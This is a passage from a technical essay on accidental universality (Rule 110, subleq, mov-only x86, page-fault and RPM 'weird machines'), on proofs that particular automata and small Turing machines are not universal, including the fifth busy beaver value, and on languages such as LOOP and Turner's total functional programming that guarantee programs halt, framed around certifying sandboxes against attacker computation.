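4. Another endless stream, of gliders called ossifiers, arrives from the left. When ossifiers meet moving data, both disappear and leave a stationary symbol at the back of the word.

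The stream of appendants supplies the repetition. An ossifier that came too early would hit the word and ruin the computation, so Cook calculates the gaps between ossifiers from the total size of the appendants, with a generous margin. The collisions also line up only if the length of every appendant is a multiple of six, so he pads each symbol with five 0s and follows each appendant with five empty appendants. The pattern 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row if and only if the original Turing machine halts. Richard later gave a second proof, using a formalism for gliders and collisions that avoids much of Cook's case-by-case checking.

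### What the simulation costs

Cook's original chain was exponentially slow because it used an ordinary tag system instead of the clockwise machine. A tag system repeatedly deletes several symbols from the front of its word and adds a string that depends only on the first of them. It has almost no way to detect which symbols are next to each other, which Cook calls the "geometry problem", so it can't store a tape as a sequence. Instead, the contents of the tape, read as a number, determine how many copies of a symbol the word contains. A tape with 20 binary cells can require a million copies, and each further cell doubles the number.

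Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, eliminated the tag system and reduced the slowdown from exponential to polynomial. In their first version, a cyclic tag system needed on the order of t³ log t steps to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. Neary later reduced this to t² log t. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), Rule 110 simulates cyclic tag systems in linear time, so this last step adds little to the slowdown. For a run of t = 1,000 steps, t² log t is about ten million, while 2^t has 302 digits. The difference matters for security because an attacker can't use a universal system that is too slow to finish a computation.

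Preparing the starting row also takes little computation. Cotler and colleagues showed in 2025 that the encoder and decoder for the whole chain, which run in polynomial time, need only memory proportional to the length of the tape. At the last link, the encoder does little more than substitution, replacing each symbol with a fixed group of gliders and picking the version that fits the group next to it. Rule 110, rather than the encoder, therefore performs the computation.

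The construction needs a starting row that already contains both endless streams, so the pattern must repeat to infinity on either side. Neary reports from work by Sutner that if a row has only finitely many 1s, an algorithm can decide whether it will ever turn into another given row. As the small example above shows, the right-hand end of the pattern never moves and the left-hand end advances exactly one cell per step, so the width of the target row gives the number of steps to run. Cook's proof does not cover rows with a blank background, but Sutner's result does not prove that Rule 110 is weak on them, since a long computation could still take place inside the growing pattern.

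Turing machines can also have simpler rules if their input is more complicated. Neary's small universal machines for an ordinary blank tape include one with 5 states and 5 symbols and one with 15 states and 2 symbols. If the tape can start with a repeating pattern on each side, 2 states and 4 symbols are enough. This trade-off is a problem for sandbox designers, because they control the rules but usually let the attacker write the input.

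Wolfram Science's *The Significance of Universality in Rule 110* concludes that people were wrong to infer from practical computers that universality requires complicated rules. The proof that Rule 110 is universal supports this conclusion, but it is weaker evidence of what a typical simple rule can do, because Wolfram picked out Rule 110 for its unusually intricate behaviour.

### A computer with one instruction

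A processor can be just as minimal, with only one instruction, "subtract and branch if not positive" (subleq). Each use of the instruction specifies two memory cells and a place in the program. The computer subtracts the first cell's value from the second's and stores the result in the second cell. If the result is zero or negative, the computer jumps to the specified place. Otherwise, it goes on to the next instruction.

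There is no instruction for addition, but subtracting a negative number does the same job. Suppose cell P contains 3, cell Q contains 4 and cell Z contains 0. Three instructions add P to Q:

| Instruction | Calculation | P | Q | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Subtract P from Z; if not positive, go to 2 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| 2. Subtract Z from Q; if not positive, go to 3 | 4 − (−3) = 7 | 3 | 7 | −3 |
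| 3. Subtract Z from Z; if not positive, go to 4 | −3 − (−3) = 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Q now contains 7, and Z is back at 0 and can be reused. The branches had no effect here because each led to the next instruction anyway.

A branch that leads backwards makes a loop. Subtracting Z from itself always gives zero, so the computer always takes the branch, which makes this an unconditional jump. Two more instructions turn the adding program into one that multiplies, with a cell N as the counter:

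- Instruction 4 subtracts 1 from N and stops the program if the result is not positive.
- Instruction 5 subtracts Z from Z and goes back to instruction 1.

If P starts at 3, N at 4 and Q at 0, the program loops four times and finishes with 12 in Q after executing 19 instructions.

The same operations are enough to simulate a Turing machine. If the machine uses the symbols 0 and 1, with 0 as the blank, the program can store the tape as two binary numbers. L holds the cells to the left of the head, and R holds the cell under the head and those to its right. In both numbers the digit nearest the head comes last, so the head is on a 1 exactly when R is odd. To change that cell from 0 to 1, the program adds 1 to R. To move right, it doubles L and adds the last digit of R to it, then halves R and drops the remainder. Loops like the one above can double and halve numbers, and the program's position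 in its code records the Turing machine's state. Marvin Minsky used this idea in the 1960s to show that a machine with a few counters is universal.

The argument requires memory cells that can hold integers of any size. A 64-bit cell could hold only 64 squares of tape. Practical programs for these computers spread their data over many cells and reach those cells by changing the addresses in their own instructions.

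### Where other constructions get their loops

In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. LifeWiki's *Universal computer* credits Conway with proving in 1982 that a finite pattern can be a universal computer. Its logic uses gliders, five-cell patterns that travel diagonally, and a stream of gliders with gaps in it can carry bits. To make a NOT gate, this signal crosses a steady stream of gliders at the right angle and timing. Gliders that meet destroy each other, so the steady stream comes out with a gap wherever the signal had a glider. For memory, Conway used blocks of four cells that gliders can push away or pull back, with the distance of each block representing a number. These blocks act as counters, like L and R above, and the counters can grow without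 limit across an empty grid, so the computer needs no infinite background. The repetition comes from glider guns, patterns that emit gliders at regular intervals for ever. Paul Rendell built a more direct Turing machine in Life in 2000, but it needs an infinitely long tape from the start.

Stephen Dolan showed in 2013 that a program can perform arbitrary computation using only `mov`, the instruction that copies data on x86 processors (the family found in most PCs), and a single unconditional jump. `mov` neither compares nor calculates, but a program can get it to do both by using data as addresses. To test whether x equals y, the program writes 0 to the memory cell numbered x, writes 1 to the cell numbered y, and reads cell x back. If x and y are both 5, the second write replaces the first, and the answer is 1. If x is 5 and y is 8, cell 5 still contains 0. The program can then use that answer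 as part of another address, to pick one of two stored values. Dolan's programs execute every instruction on every pass, and these choices determine which results take effect. The jump at the end of the program starts the next pass. Gwern's catalogue lists a version of the game Doom that runs on `mov`. According to a reader in a Hacker News discussion of the catalogue, it draws about one frame every seven hours.

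An x86 processor can even compute without executing any instructions. It looks up each memory address in a set of tables, and when it finds no valid entry (a page fault), it saves some data and starts a handler. Bangert and colleagues built a computer from this mechanism in *The Page-Fault Weird Machine* (2013). They set up the tables so that every handler faults as soon as it starts. Each time the processor saves the data, it lowers a stored number, and when that number can go no lower, it raises a different fault, which starts a different handler. The result is another machine that subtracts and branches, and it loops because each fault causes the next.

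RPM installs software packages on Fedora, CentOS and other versions of Linux. Each package has metadata listing the packages it should be installed with and those it conflicts with. Ali and colleagues used this metadata to run Rule 110. Each cell at each step has its own package, and the cell is 1 if the package is installed and 0 if not. The metadata marks a cell's package for installation whenever RPM installs or updates the previous step's package for that cell or either neighbour. It also lists a conflict with each of the three combinations that give 0 in the rule table: all three packages installed, only the left one, or none. RPM works out which packages it can install, and those are the 1s in the next row.

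The client's regular updates provide the repetition. Before each update, a malicious repository publishes the packages for the next step, following a fixed scheme and without needing to compute the new row. Ali and colleagues ran the system overnight on a virtual machine with 1 GB of memory, and it accumulated more than 25,000 packages without becoming unstable.

Their claim of universality has a gap. They state that any Turing machine can be encoded as a row with finitely many 1s, and their repository treats everything beyond the outermost 1s as 0, but Cook's construction needs the infinite streams on both sides. The repository could probably close the gap by publishing a further stretch of each stream at every step, in packages that always install. As described, the construction shows that RPM can run Rule 110 on a blank background, which nobody has shown to be enough for universality.

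### Outside loops and unlimited memory

RPM's dependency rules do not loop on their own, because each update solves one dependency problem and ends. The system that might be universal combines those rules with a schedule of updates and a repository that keeps publishing new packages. One could correctly certify that dependency solving always stops, but not that RPM as a whole does, because a package can also contain triggers, which are scripts that RPM runs when it installs certain other packages. Ali and colleagues found that a trigger can start another installation in the background, so RPM can loop by itself.

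Gwern puts systems that need a person to drive them in a separate category. Microsoft PowerPoint's animations can implement a Turing machine if someone keeps clicking the only active object on the slide. CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, can run Rule 110 if mouse clicks act as its clock. The person makes no decisions, so the slides or the stylesheet do the computing. But each click does only a limited amount of work, so the danger depends on who or what supplies the next one. Nobody will click through a presentation ten million times, and a computer that checks for updates every hour will take only 8,760 steps a year unattended, which is very little computation given Rule 110's overhead.

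A system that relies on an outside loop can later gain one of its own. According to Gwern, as of February 2026 Chrome has apparently removed the need for clicks to keep a CSS computation running, and somebody has built an x86 processor in CSS. A certificate that relied on the absence of a clock would have become false when a browser update added one, even though the stylesheet's author had changed nothing.

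All these constructions also assume unlimited memory. Most make the usual idealisation, keeping the system's rules and letting its storage grow. Ali and colleagues, for instance, point out that RPM sets no limit on the number of installed packages. For `mov`, the idealisation also has to change the rules, because the x86 instruction set fixes the number of bits in an address. Gwern's list of possible cases includes the Unix commands `find` and `mkdir`, which together can run Rule 110 on a row whose maximum width the user sets beforehand. With that limit they are strictly a finite automaton, but this would offer no reassurance if the width were a billion cells.

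### Accidental and surprising cases

Gwern distinguishes accidentally universal systems from surprisingly universal ones, though he admits that surprise varies from person to person. He argues that configuration formats, templating languages, text editors with search-and-replace and games that support scripting almost always turn out to be universal, which should not surprise anyone who knows the theory. His list of surprising systems includes `mov`, SVG images and Langton's ant, an automaton in which a single moving square follows two rules and whose universality took 14 years to prove. The Game of Life is on neither list, because Conway chose its rules for their complex behaviour.

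The distinction still helps a certifier, because the accidental cases have warning signs a reviewer can look for. Gwern mentions string substitution, Boolean logic, cells that change according to their neighbours, and operations whose running time depends on their data. The surprising cases show that finding nothing suspicious does not prove a system is not universal.

Gwern also makes the stronger claim that it is difficult to write a useful system that is not universal. His catalogue can't establish this because it lists only successes. People who try and fail to build a computer out of some file format rarely write about it, so we can't tell from the list what proportion of restricted systems are universal.

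### Whether a universal system is dangerous

Gwern describes universality as an escape hatch from a small, predictable system to "one which could do anything". In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter whose paper Gwern cites objected that this conflates the ability to compute any function with the ability an attacker needs, which is to push the victim's machine into states that it should never be able to reach. Another commenter observed that a secure interpreter for Brainfuck, a tiny universal language that can only read and print characters, is much easier to write than a program that safely unpacks a ZIP file to disk.

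Others replied that the distinction often makes little difference in practice. If the program hosting the unintended computer already has access to private data and the internet, an attacker who can compute inside it may need nothing more. This is a good reason to restrict the host program's access, but it does not show that universality creates the danger, since the program already had that access.

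The page-fault machine supports the objection. Only software with the operating system's privileges can set up the tables it needs, so anyone who can program it already controls the computer.

RPM metadata can itself cause network requests. When a client decides to install a package, it requests that package from the repository, so an attacker who runs the repository's server learns which cells have become 1 and can read off the result of the computation. This leak does not require an automaton, since a single package that installs only if some other program is present would reveal to the server whether the victim has that program. Universality would let the attacker process such facts on the victim's machine before collecting the answer, but a designer would have to change what the client requests to close the channel, however weak the dependency language was.

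## Proofs that particular systems are too weak to be universal

A proof that a system is too weak to be universal must rule out every way of building a computer inside it, including those nobody has thought of, so failed attempts to build one are not enough. No method can do this for every cellular automaton, because intrinsic universality is undecidable, but mathematicians have done it for many individual systems. They usually find something that every universal system must be able to do and show that the system in question can't do it.

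### Splitting a row between two people

One approach measures how much information has to travel across an automaton's row. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (Goles, Meunier and colleagues, 2009) divides a starting row of 2n + 1 cells, just enough to determine the centre cell's state after n steps, between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice sees the n cells on the left, Bob sees the centre cell and the n cells on the right, and together they must work out the centre cell's final state. Both know the rule and can calculate without limit, so the paper counts only the bits they send each other in the worst case. Alice can always send Bob all her cells, which takes n bits if each cell has two states.

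For an intrinsically universal automaton, Alice and Bob can't do much better than that. The proof starts with an automaton for which they can't do any better. In a simplified version, each cell holds three bits. One bit moves one cell right at each step, another moves one cell left, and the third is a flag that stays in place. The flag starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 if two moving 1s arrive in its cell together. Alice's half contains n right-moving bits and Bob's contains n left-moving bits. These bits reach the centre in pairs, so the flag there ends at 1 exactly when some pair consists of two 1s.

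Suppose Alice and Bob could always find the flag's final value by exchanging fewer than n bits. Consider the 2^n cases in which Bob's bit is the opposite of Alice's in every pair, so that the flag stays at 0. There are fewer than 2^n possible conversations, so two of these cases must produce the same one. Now give Alice her bits from the first case and Bob his bits from the second. Each of them hears exactly what they heard before, so the conversation is the same again and they answer 0. They also answer 0 if Alice has her bits from the second case and Bob has his from the first. But Alice's bits differ somewhere between the two cases, and at that place one of these two mixtures pairs a 1 with a 1. The right answer there is 1, so no such method exists. (Goles and colleagues use a flag that flips whenever two 1s meet, which needs a different proof but keeps the automaton reversible.)

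An intrinsically universal automaton can simulate the flag automaton, using a fixed block of cells for each cell and a fixed number of steps for each step. Alice and Bob can then predict the flag automaton by translating their halves into blocks and predicting the universal automaton. The translation changes the number of bits they must exchange only by constant factors. Since predicting the flag automaton takes n bits, predicting the universal one must take a number of bits proportional to n. Any automaton that Alice and Bob can predict with far fewer bits, such as √n or log n, is therefore not intrinsically universal.

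### Rule 132, worked in full

In binary, 132 is 10000100, so under Rule 132 a cell is 1 at the next step only if it is 1 now and its two neighbours are equal. A 0 therefore never changes, and neither does a 1 between two 0s. In a longer block of 1s, the cell at each end has one 0 and one 1 as neighbours and turns to 0, so the block loses one cell from each end at every step. A block of five goes from 11111 to 01110 to 00100 and then stays the same. A block of four goes from 1111 to 0110 to 0000.

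If the centre cell starts at 0, Bob can see that it will end at 0. Otherwise, let a be the number of consecutive 1s directly to its left and b the number directly to its right.

- If a = b, the block shrinks evenly onto the centre cell, which stays 1 for ever.
- If a is smaller than b, the left edge of the block reaches the centre cell after a steps. The cell still has a 1 on its right and now has a 0 on its left, so it turns to 0 at the next step. Because a is at most n − 1, this happens within the n steps.
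- If b is smaller than a, the same thing happens from the right.

The centre cell therefore ends at 1 exactly when it starts at 1 and a = b. Alice only has to send Bob a, a number from 0 to n, and he can then work out the centre cell's final state. For n = 1,000 her message takes 10 bits instead of 1,000, and for n = 1,000,000 it takes 20. The message length grows like log n, so Rule 132 is not intrinsically universal. *Unraveling simplicity in elementary cellular automata* (Meunier, 2014) gives this protocol.

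A computer can help find such protocols. For a small n, it can list what the centre cell will do for every combination of Alice's half and Bob's half, then count how many of Alice's halves behave differently. Under Rule 132 with n = 6, she has 64 possible halves but only seven kinds, one for each value of a from 0 to 6. If the count grows slowly as n increases, a protocol that needs little communication probably exists, and researchers can look for a proof that works for every n.

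### When the centre cell is hard to predict

An automaton can require a lot of communication to predict without being intrinsically universal. The automaton with the flipping flag is reversible, so it cannot simulate automata that destroy information, yet predicting its centre cell takes the full n bits of communication. Goles and colleagues therefore give Alice and Bob two further problems. In the first, they must decide whether changes to a finite stretch of a repeating background will spread without limit. In the second, the row is closed into a ring, and they must decide whether it ends in a cycle of at most k steps. For an intrinsically universal automaton, the first problem requires a lot of communication for some background, and the second does for some k. If either problem never requires much communication, the automaton is not intrinsically universal, even if predicting its centre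 cell does.

The spreading problem gave a much shorter and simpler proof for Rule 218 than an earlier argument based on the centre cell. Under this rule, two adjacent 1s never change, so they act as a wall. If walls appear in the repeating background, they recur at regular intervals and trap any alteration between them. If no walls ever appear, any alteration spreads by one cell per step in both directions, so Alice needs to send only one bit, to say whether her half differs from the background. Goles and colleagues used the same problem for Rule 94, whose centre cell seemed hard to predict with little communication. They believed that nobody had previously given a complete formal proof of this kind for a particular elementary rule, even where pictures of its behaviour made the answer look obvious.

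Some rules are easy to handle, such as Rule 90, under which a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Alice can work out the final centre cell as if Bob's cells were all 0, and Bob can do the same with hers. The cell is actually 1 exactly when their results differ, so one of them only needs to send the other a single bit.

### The 88 elementary rules

The 256 elementary rules reduce to 88 that are really different, because swapping left with right or 0 with 1 often turns one rule into another that behaves in the same way. Meunier went through these 88 systematically and concluded, mostly with proofs of a few lines, that 55 are not intrinsically universal.

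The preprint states that Rule 127 turns every cell to 1 after one step, but three adjacent 1s give a 0. This error doesn't affect the conclusion, because Rule 127 is Rule 1 with 0 and 1 swapped, and Rule 1 has its own proof. The preprint's list of 33 rules whose status "remains open" also wrongly includes four rules. The preprint itself deals with Rule 204, under which no cell ever changes, and Rule 152. Goles and colleagues had already settled Rule 33 and Rule 164 (which is Rule 218 with 0 and 1 swapped). If all the individual proofs are right, the two papers together exclude 59 rules and leave 29 open.

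Rule 110 is one of the 29. Ollinger describes two other ways to exclude an automaton. One is to show that an algorithm can decide whether a given pattern will ever appear, and the other is to show that short-range prediction is easier than P-complete. Neither works on Rule 110, because the first problem is undecidable for it and the second is P-complete. Ollinger adds that the collisions in Cook's construction can't be used to prove intrinsic universality either, contrary to Wolfram's claim.

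### Excluded automata that can still run any program

This method can rule out only intrinsic universality, so a system that it certifies may still be able to run Turing machines. Goles and colleagues show this by building automata that run Turing machines but that Alice and Bob can predict with little communication.

The first of these automata runs a Turing machine slowly. Its row contains the machine's single head and a particle that bounces back and forth inside a marked zone. The zone gets longer with every pass, and the head can move only when the particle goes by, so t moves of the head take about t² steps. In a million steps, the head makes about a thousand moves, so only cells within about a thousand of it can affect the result. Alice sends Bob the cells in that range that are in her half. The amount she sends grows like √n, which is slow enough to rule out intrinsic universality,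 but the automaton can run a universal Turing machine and its short-range prediction problem is P-complete.

The second example simulates a machine with two counters. A counter holding a million takes up a million cells, but Alice can send its value in 20 bits. Once Alice and Bob have exchanged the counter values, they have to decide whether the machine will ever halt. No algorithm can do this, but the model puts no limit on what they can compute and counts only the bits they exchange. They can therefore solve the spreading problem for this automaton by exchanging about log n bits, even though the problem is undecidable.

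Relying on such a certificate to keep arbitrary programs out of a sandbox would be a serious mistake. The method detects automata that cannot process information everywhere in the row at once, and a single processor working its way along a tape doesn't do that either. The individual proofs are worth reading as well as the conclusions, because they often establish more than the theorem requires. For example, the analysis of Rule 132 shows that any row with finitely many 1s stops changing after at most half as many steps as the length of its longest block, so nobody could run a general computation in it under any sensible definition.

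### Checking every five-state machine

There are only finitely many Turing machines of a given size, so another way to establish a limit is to check all of them. The best-known project of this kind is the busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. If we know S(n), we can determine whether such a machine halts from a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine that is still running after that will never halt.

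The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, completed in 2024, that no halting five-state machine runs longer.

A five-state machine's table has ten entries with 21 possibilities each, which makes about 16.7 trillion tables. Many differ only in the names of the states or in entries that the machine never uses. The proof avoids this duplication by starting with an empty table and filling in entries as the machines run. Whenever a machine reaches a blank entry, the proof creates a new machine for each useful way of filling it. Once the proof shows that a machine will never halt, it leaves that machine's remaining entries blank. This reduces the number of machines to 181,385,789,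 of which 48,379,894 halt.

The proof puts each machine through a series of deciders, programs that answer "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". A decider is a sound but incomplete checker, and each one passes the machines it can't handle to the next:

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine for a limited time and looking for loops | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets built from short tape patterns | 6,005,142 |
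| Closed sets built from repeated words | 6,577 |
| Closed sets supplied in advance | 40 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

A closed set of configurations contains the starting one and no halting one, and one step from any member leads to another member. A machine that starts in such a set can never halt. For example, suppose that a machine in state A halts if it reads 1, and that if it reads 0, it writes 1, moves right and stays in state A. The configurations in which the machine is in state A and there are only 0s under the head and to its right form a closed set. The blank tape is one of them, each leads to another in one step, and none is halting. The set also includes many tapes that the machine will never produce. Including them makes the method practical, because a large set with a simple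 description is much easier to check than the exact list of configurations the machine visits.

For 40 machines, people found the closed sets beforehand, with other programs or by hand, and the proof only checks them. This approach suits any certificate that is hard to find but easy to check.

Even so, 13 machines remained that no decider could resolve. One of them, Skelet #1, starts repeating a pattern only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps, and each repetition takes more than eight billion steps. Another, Skelet #17, required a formal proof of almost 7,000 lines. Blanchard and colleagues describe two years of work by an online collaboration, which built on methods and a list of difficult machines that Georgi Georgiev published in 2003.

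### What the computer-checked proof covers

The proof is written for Coq (since renamed Rocq), software that checks every step of a formal proof. It covers the enumeration as well as the deciders, so readers do not have to trust that the enumeration includes every machine. Coq verifies that the algorithms are correct and then runs them, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, which fill a 121-line file. The proof relies on one extra axiom, that two functions are equal if they give equal results for every input. Almost all mathematicians accept this axiom.

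The older proof for four-state machines required more trust. Allen Brady, who published it in 1983, had dealt with the last few machines by studying long printouts until he was satisfied that they would never stop. The Coq proof confirms his answer, but it does not directly cover Blanchard and colleagues' finding that a halting five-state machine can leave at most 4,098 ones on the tape. They used ordinary programs to calculate this figure from the verified list of machines, and three independent calculations agreed.

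### Why six states are so much harder

Whether a six-state machine halts can depend on an unsolved problem in number theory. The best-known example, Antihydra, stores a number on its tape and repeatedly multiplies it by 3/2, rounding down. Starting from 8, it gets 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and so on. It also keeps a counter, which goes up by 2 after each even number and down by 1 after each odd number. The machine halts if an odd number comes up when the counter is at 0, which would require odd numbers to have appeared more than twice as often as even ones.

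If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, the counter keeps growing and the machine runs for ever. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the chance that Antihydra ever halts at less than 1 in 10^200,000,000, treating odd and even numbers as coin tosses and allowing for the steps already computed. But nobody can prove that it runs for ever. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle for decades. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

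Antihydra is one of about a dozen known six-state machines of this kind. In 2025, roughly 1,200 of about 33 billion six-state machines remained undecided. Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), because Brady made the same prediction about S(5) in 1990.

There is a firmer limit on what can be proved about larger machines. A 25-state machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so determining S(25) would involve settling that conjecture. A 748-state machine can search for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and halt if it finds one. If set theory is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that this machine runs for ever or prove the value of S(748). 748 is only an upper bound on the number of states needed for such a machine, and later constructions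 appear to have reduced it to 432.

### Small machines that are universal and small machines that are not

The busy beaver results cover only what a machine does on a blank tape. A universal machine can run any program written on its tape, so its behaviour without a program is little evidence of whether it is universal. Blanchard and colleagues therefore list the existence of a universal five-state machine as an open question. Conversely, Antihydra need not be universal to behave as it does on a blank tape, because a single calculation that nobody understands can make a system impossible to certify as halting.

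Proofs that no Turing machine of a given size is universal must cover every possible input, and they have been found only for very small machines. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys these proofs and the smallest known universal machines. For two-symbol machines with up to three states, an algorithm can decide halting on every input, so none of them can be universal in the usual sense. The smallest known universal machine with two symbols has 15 states. For two-symbol machines with four to 14 states, the survey reports neither a universal machine nor a proof that none exists. One-state machines are too weak however many symbols they have. Pavlotskaya claimed the same for machines with two states and three symbols but did not publish a proof.

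These limits assume that the machine halts when it finishes and that the unused part of its tape is blank. If the tape starts with a repeating pattern on each side, six states and two symbols are enough, as are three states and three symbols, or two states and four symbols. Repetition saves states because a universal machine normally marks its place in the stored program as it reads and must clean up the marks afterwards. With endless copies of the program, it can leave the marks and move on to a fresh copy. The six-state machine simulates Rule 110 and never halts. As *Small weakly universal Turing machines* points out, a proof about halting can't exclude such a machine, and for a machine that never halts one must first decide what counts as finishing.

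For a few restrictions, the exact boundary between machines that can be universal and those that cannot is known. Margenstern and Pavlotskaya showed that a two-symbol Turing machine cannot be universal if it has only one instruction that moves left, or only one that moves right. Some universal machines have just two instructions for one direction, with no limit on the number for the other. Neary and Woods also describe Post machines, which can either write or move in a single step but not both. Halting is decidable for all Post machines with two states, but some with three are universal. In such cases, a certifier can establish non-universality by counting the instructions or states in the machine's table. A count above the boundary does not establish universality, since most of those machines are not universal either. The boundary also depends on the exact type of machine, so the proof for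 two-state Post machines does not cover a two-state machine that can write and move in the same step.

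## Languages and run-time limits that guarantee a program stops

Designers who can still choose an environment's rules can ensure that every program stops, without waiting for a proof that the environment can't perform arbitrary computation. They can restrict the language so that nobody can write an endless program in it, or they can allow any program, count its steps as it runs, and stop it at a limit.

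### Loops that fix their number of passes in advance

Meyer and Ritchie (1967), in *The Complexity of Loop Programs*, describe a language, usually known as LOOP, with only five kinds of instruction. Its programs work on registers, each of which holds a whole number of any size:

- X = Y copies the number in Y into X.
- X = X + 1 adds one to X.
- X = 0 sets X to zero.
- LOOP X marks the start of a block of instructions.
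- END marks the end of the block, which the computer carries out as many times as the number that X held on reaching the LOOP instruction.

The number of passes through a LOOP block depends only on the value of X at the start. In the program "LOOP X, X = X + 1, END", every pass increases X, but if X starts at 5, the block runs five times and leaves X at 10. If the computer checked X again before each pass, this program would never stop.

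Every LOOP program stops, whatever its registers contain at the start. A single assignment takes one step. If two blocks always stop, running one after the other always stops. If a block always stops, repeating it x times always stops too, because the number of passes is fixed before the first one begins. Every LOOP program consists of assignments combined in these two ways, so by induction they all stop.

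Meyer and Ritchie prove that the functions LOOP can compute are exactly the primitive recursive functions, the class for which Rice's result still holds. This class consists of a few trivial functions, such as adding one, and everything that can be built from them in two ways. One way is to use one function's result as another's input. The other is to define a function f by a starting value f(0) and a rule for getting f(y + 1) from y and f(y). A LOOP program computes f(y) by putting f(0) in a register and applying the rule y times. Multiplication, exponentiation and finding the xth prime are primitive recursive, so the restriction excludes very little that a programmer would normally want to calculate.

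It also excludes very few slow programs. This one has a loop inside a loop, and X starts at 0:

1. X = X + 1
2. LOOP N
3. LOOP X
4. X = X + 1
5. END
6. END

The inner loop doubles X, and the outer loop repeats the doubling N times, so the program leaves 2^N in X after 2^N assignments. If N is 40, this is about 1.1 × 10^12 steps, or 18 minutes at a billion steps a second. If N is 80, it takes about 38 million years. With a third level of nesting, a program can repeat the exponentiation, and an input of 5 then produces 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits.

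The text of a LOOP program gives an upper limit on its running time. For a program with k instructions and loops at most two deep, one computes the limit by starting with the largest input and replacing x with 2^x, k times. For the six-line program with N = 40, the limit is a tower of six 2s with 40 on top, although the program takes only 2^40 steps. Meyer and Ritchie admit that their limits have no practical value. They remark that a program that needed the limit for loops seven deep would outlast the Milky Way on any input larger than two, and "might just as well contain an infinite loop".

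Better analysis can lower the run-time limit for many programs, but no method can do so in every case where a lower limit exists. A LOOP program can simulate any Turing machine M for n steps and, if M has stopped by then, compute a tower of 2s of height n, which needs loops three deep. For large enough n, the program exceeds the limit for loops two deep only if M stops. A method that could always identify which of these programs stay within that lower limit would therefore solve the halting problem. Meyer and Ritchie prove the corresponding result for every depth of three or more.

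### Languages limited to polynomial time

The six-line program is slow because the inner loop runs X times while the outer loop keeps increasing X. In 1992, Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook published rules that prevent this. The rules divide a function's arguments into normal and safe ones. Only a normal argument can control how many times a calculation repeats, and it allows one repetition per binary digit, so the number 40 (101000 in binary) allows six. The result of a repeated calculation counts as safe, so it can't control how many times a later calculation in the same definition repeats. Bellantoni and Cook proved that these rules allow exactly the functions that a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time.

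Removing a data operation can have a similar effect. *The Expressive Power of Higher-Order Types, or, Life without CONS* studies small languages that lack cons, the operation that builds lists, so a program can read its input list but can't construct a new one. If functions in such a language take only data as arguments, the language can answer exactly the yes-or-no questions about lists of bits that are solvable in polynomial time. If functions can also take other functions as arguments, it can answer every such question solvable in exponential time. Adding this feature would therefore invalidate a certificate that the language is limited to polynomial-time questions. The theorem doesn't limit the running time of each program, because a function can still call itself forever.

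Even polynomial time can be too long. Meyer and Ritchie point out that their objection to enormous limits also applies to a limit of x^7. For an input of 1,000, that allows 10^21 steps, which would take more than 30,000 years at a billion steps a second.

### Total functional programming

LOOP is too basic for everyday work. Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, proposes a more comfortable language in which every program stops. Its programs consist of function definitions, as in Haskell, and repetition comes from functions that call themselves. Turner first called the approach strong functional programming, but the name that has stuck is the title of a later paper, *Total Functional Programming* (2004). The original proposal has three rules:

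1. Every built-in operation must give an answer for every input. Turner defines 0/0 as 0, for example.
2. A data type can't contain functions that take values of that same type as input.
3. A function can call itself only on a part of its argument. Given n + 1 it can call itself on n, and given a list it can call itself on the rest of the list after the first element.

The second rule prevents programs from running forever even though no function in them calls itself by name. Without the rule, a programmer could define a function that takes a package, unpacks the function inside, and applies it to the whole package. If the package contained that same function, the program would never stop.

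Turner's language can compute more functions than LOOP because its functions can take other functions as arguments. It can compute every function that one can prove total (certain to give an answer) in ordinary first-order arithmetic, including Ackermann's function, which grows faster than every primitive recursive function.

Programmers have to rewrite some algorithms. Quicksort breaks the third rule because it calls itself on two new lists, one of smaller elements and one of larger, which are not parts of the original list in the rule's sense. Treesort is acceptable because it puts the elements into a tree and then works through the branches, and each version of Quicksort has a matching version of Treesort that makes exactly the same comparisons. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor is hard to express naturally under the rules. Turner estimates that about 80% of the algorithms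 people ordinarily write already follow the rules. This is his impression from trying examples, so it is weak evidence about the programs in any particular sandbox.

For awkward cases, Turner describes a method he calls a sledge-hammer. If the programmer can calculate an upper limit on the number of calls, the function can take that limit as an extra argument and reduce it by one with each call. This satisfies the third rule because n is a part of n + 1. The language can therefore express any algorithm whose running time somebody knows how to bound, and the extra argument is a form of metering written into the program.

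An operating system is a harder case because it should keep answering requests indefinitely. Turner allows for such programs by separating data, which is always finite, from codata, which can be infinite. A function that produces codata can run forever as long as it delivers another element at each stage. For example, a function can output an endless sequence of 1s, but a function that adds up the whole sequence is not allowed, because it would never deliver anything.

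A certificate for a program in Turner's language therefore also has to cover the program that hosts it. The successive configurations of a Turing machine form an infinite stream, and each can be computed quickly from the one before, so Turner's language allows a function that lists them. If the host program keeps fetching the next configuration until the machine halts, the two programs together can perform any computation. As with RPM and its schedule of updates, every step can be guaranteed to finish even though the whole system is not.

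### What a total language cannot express

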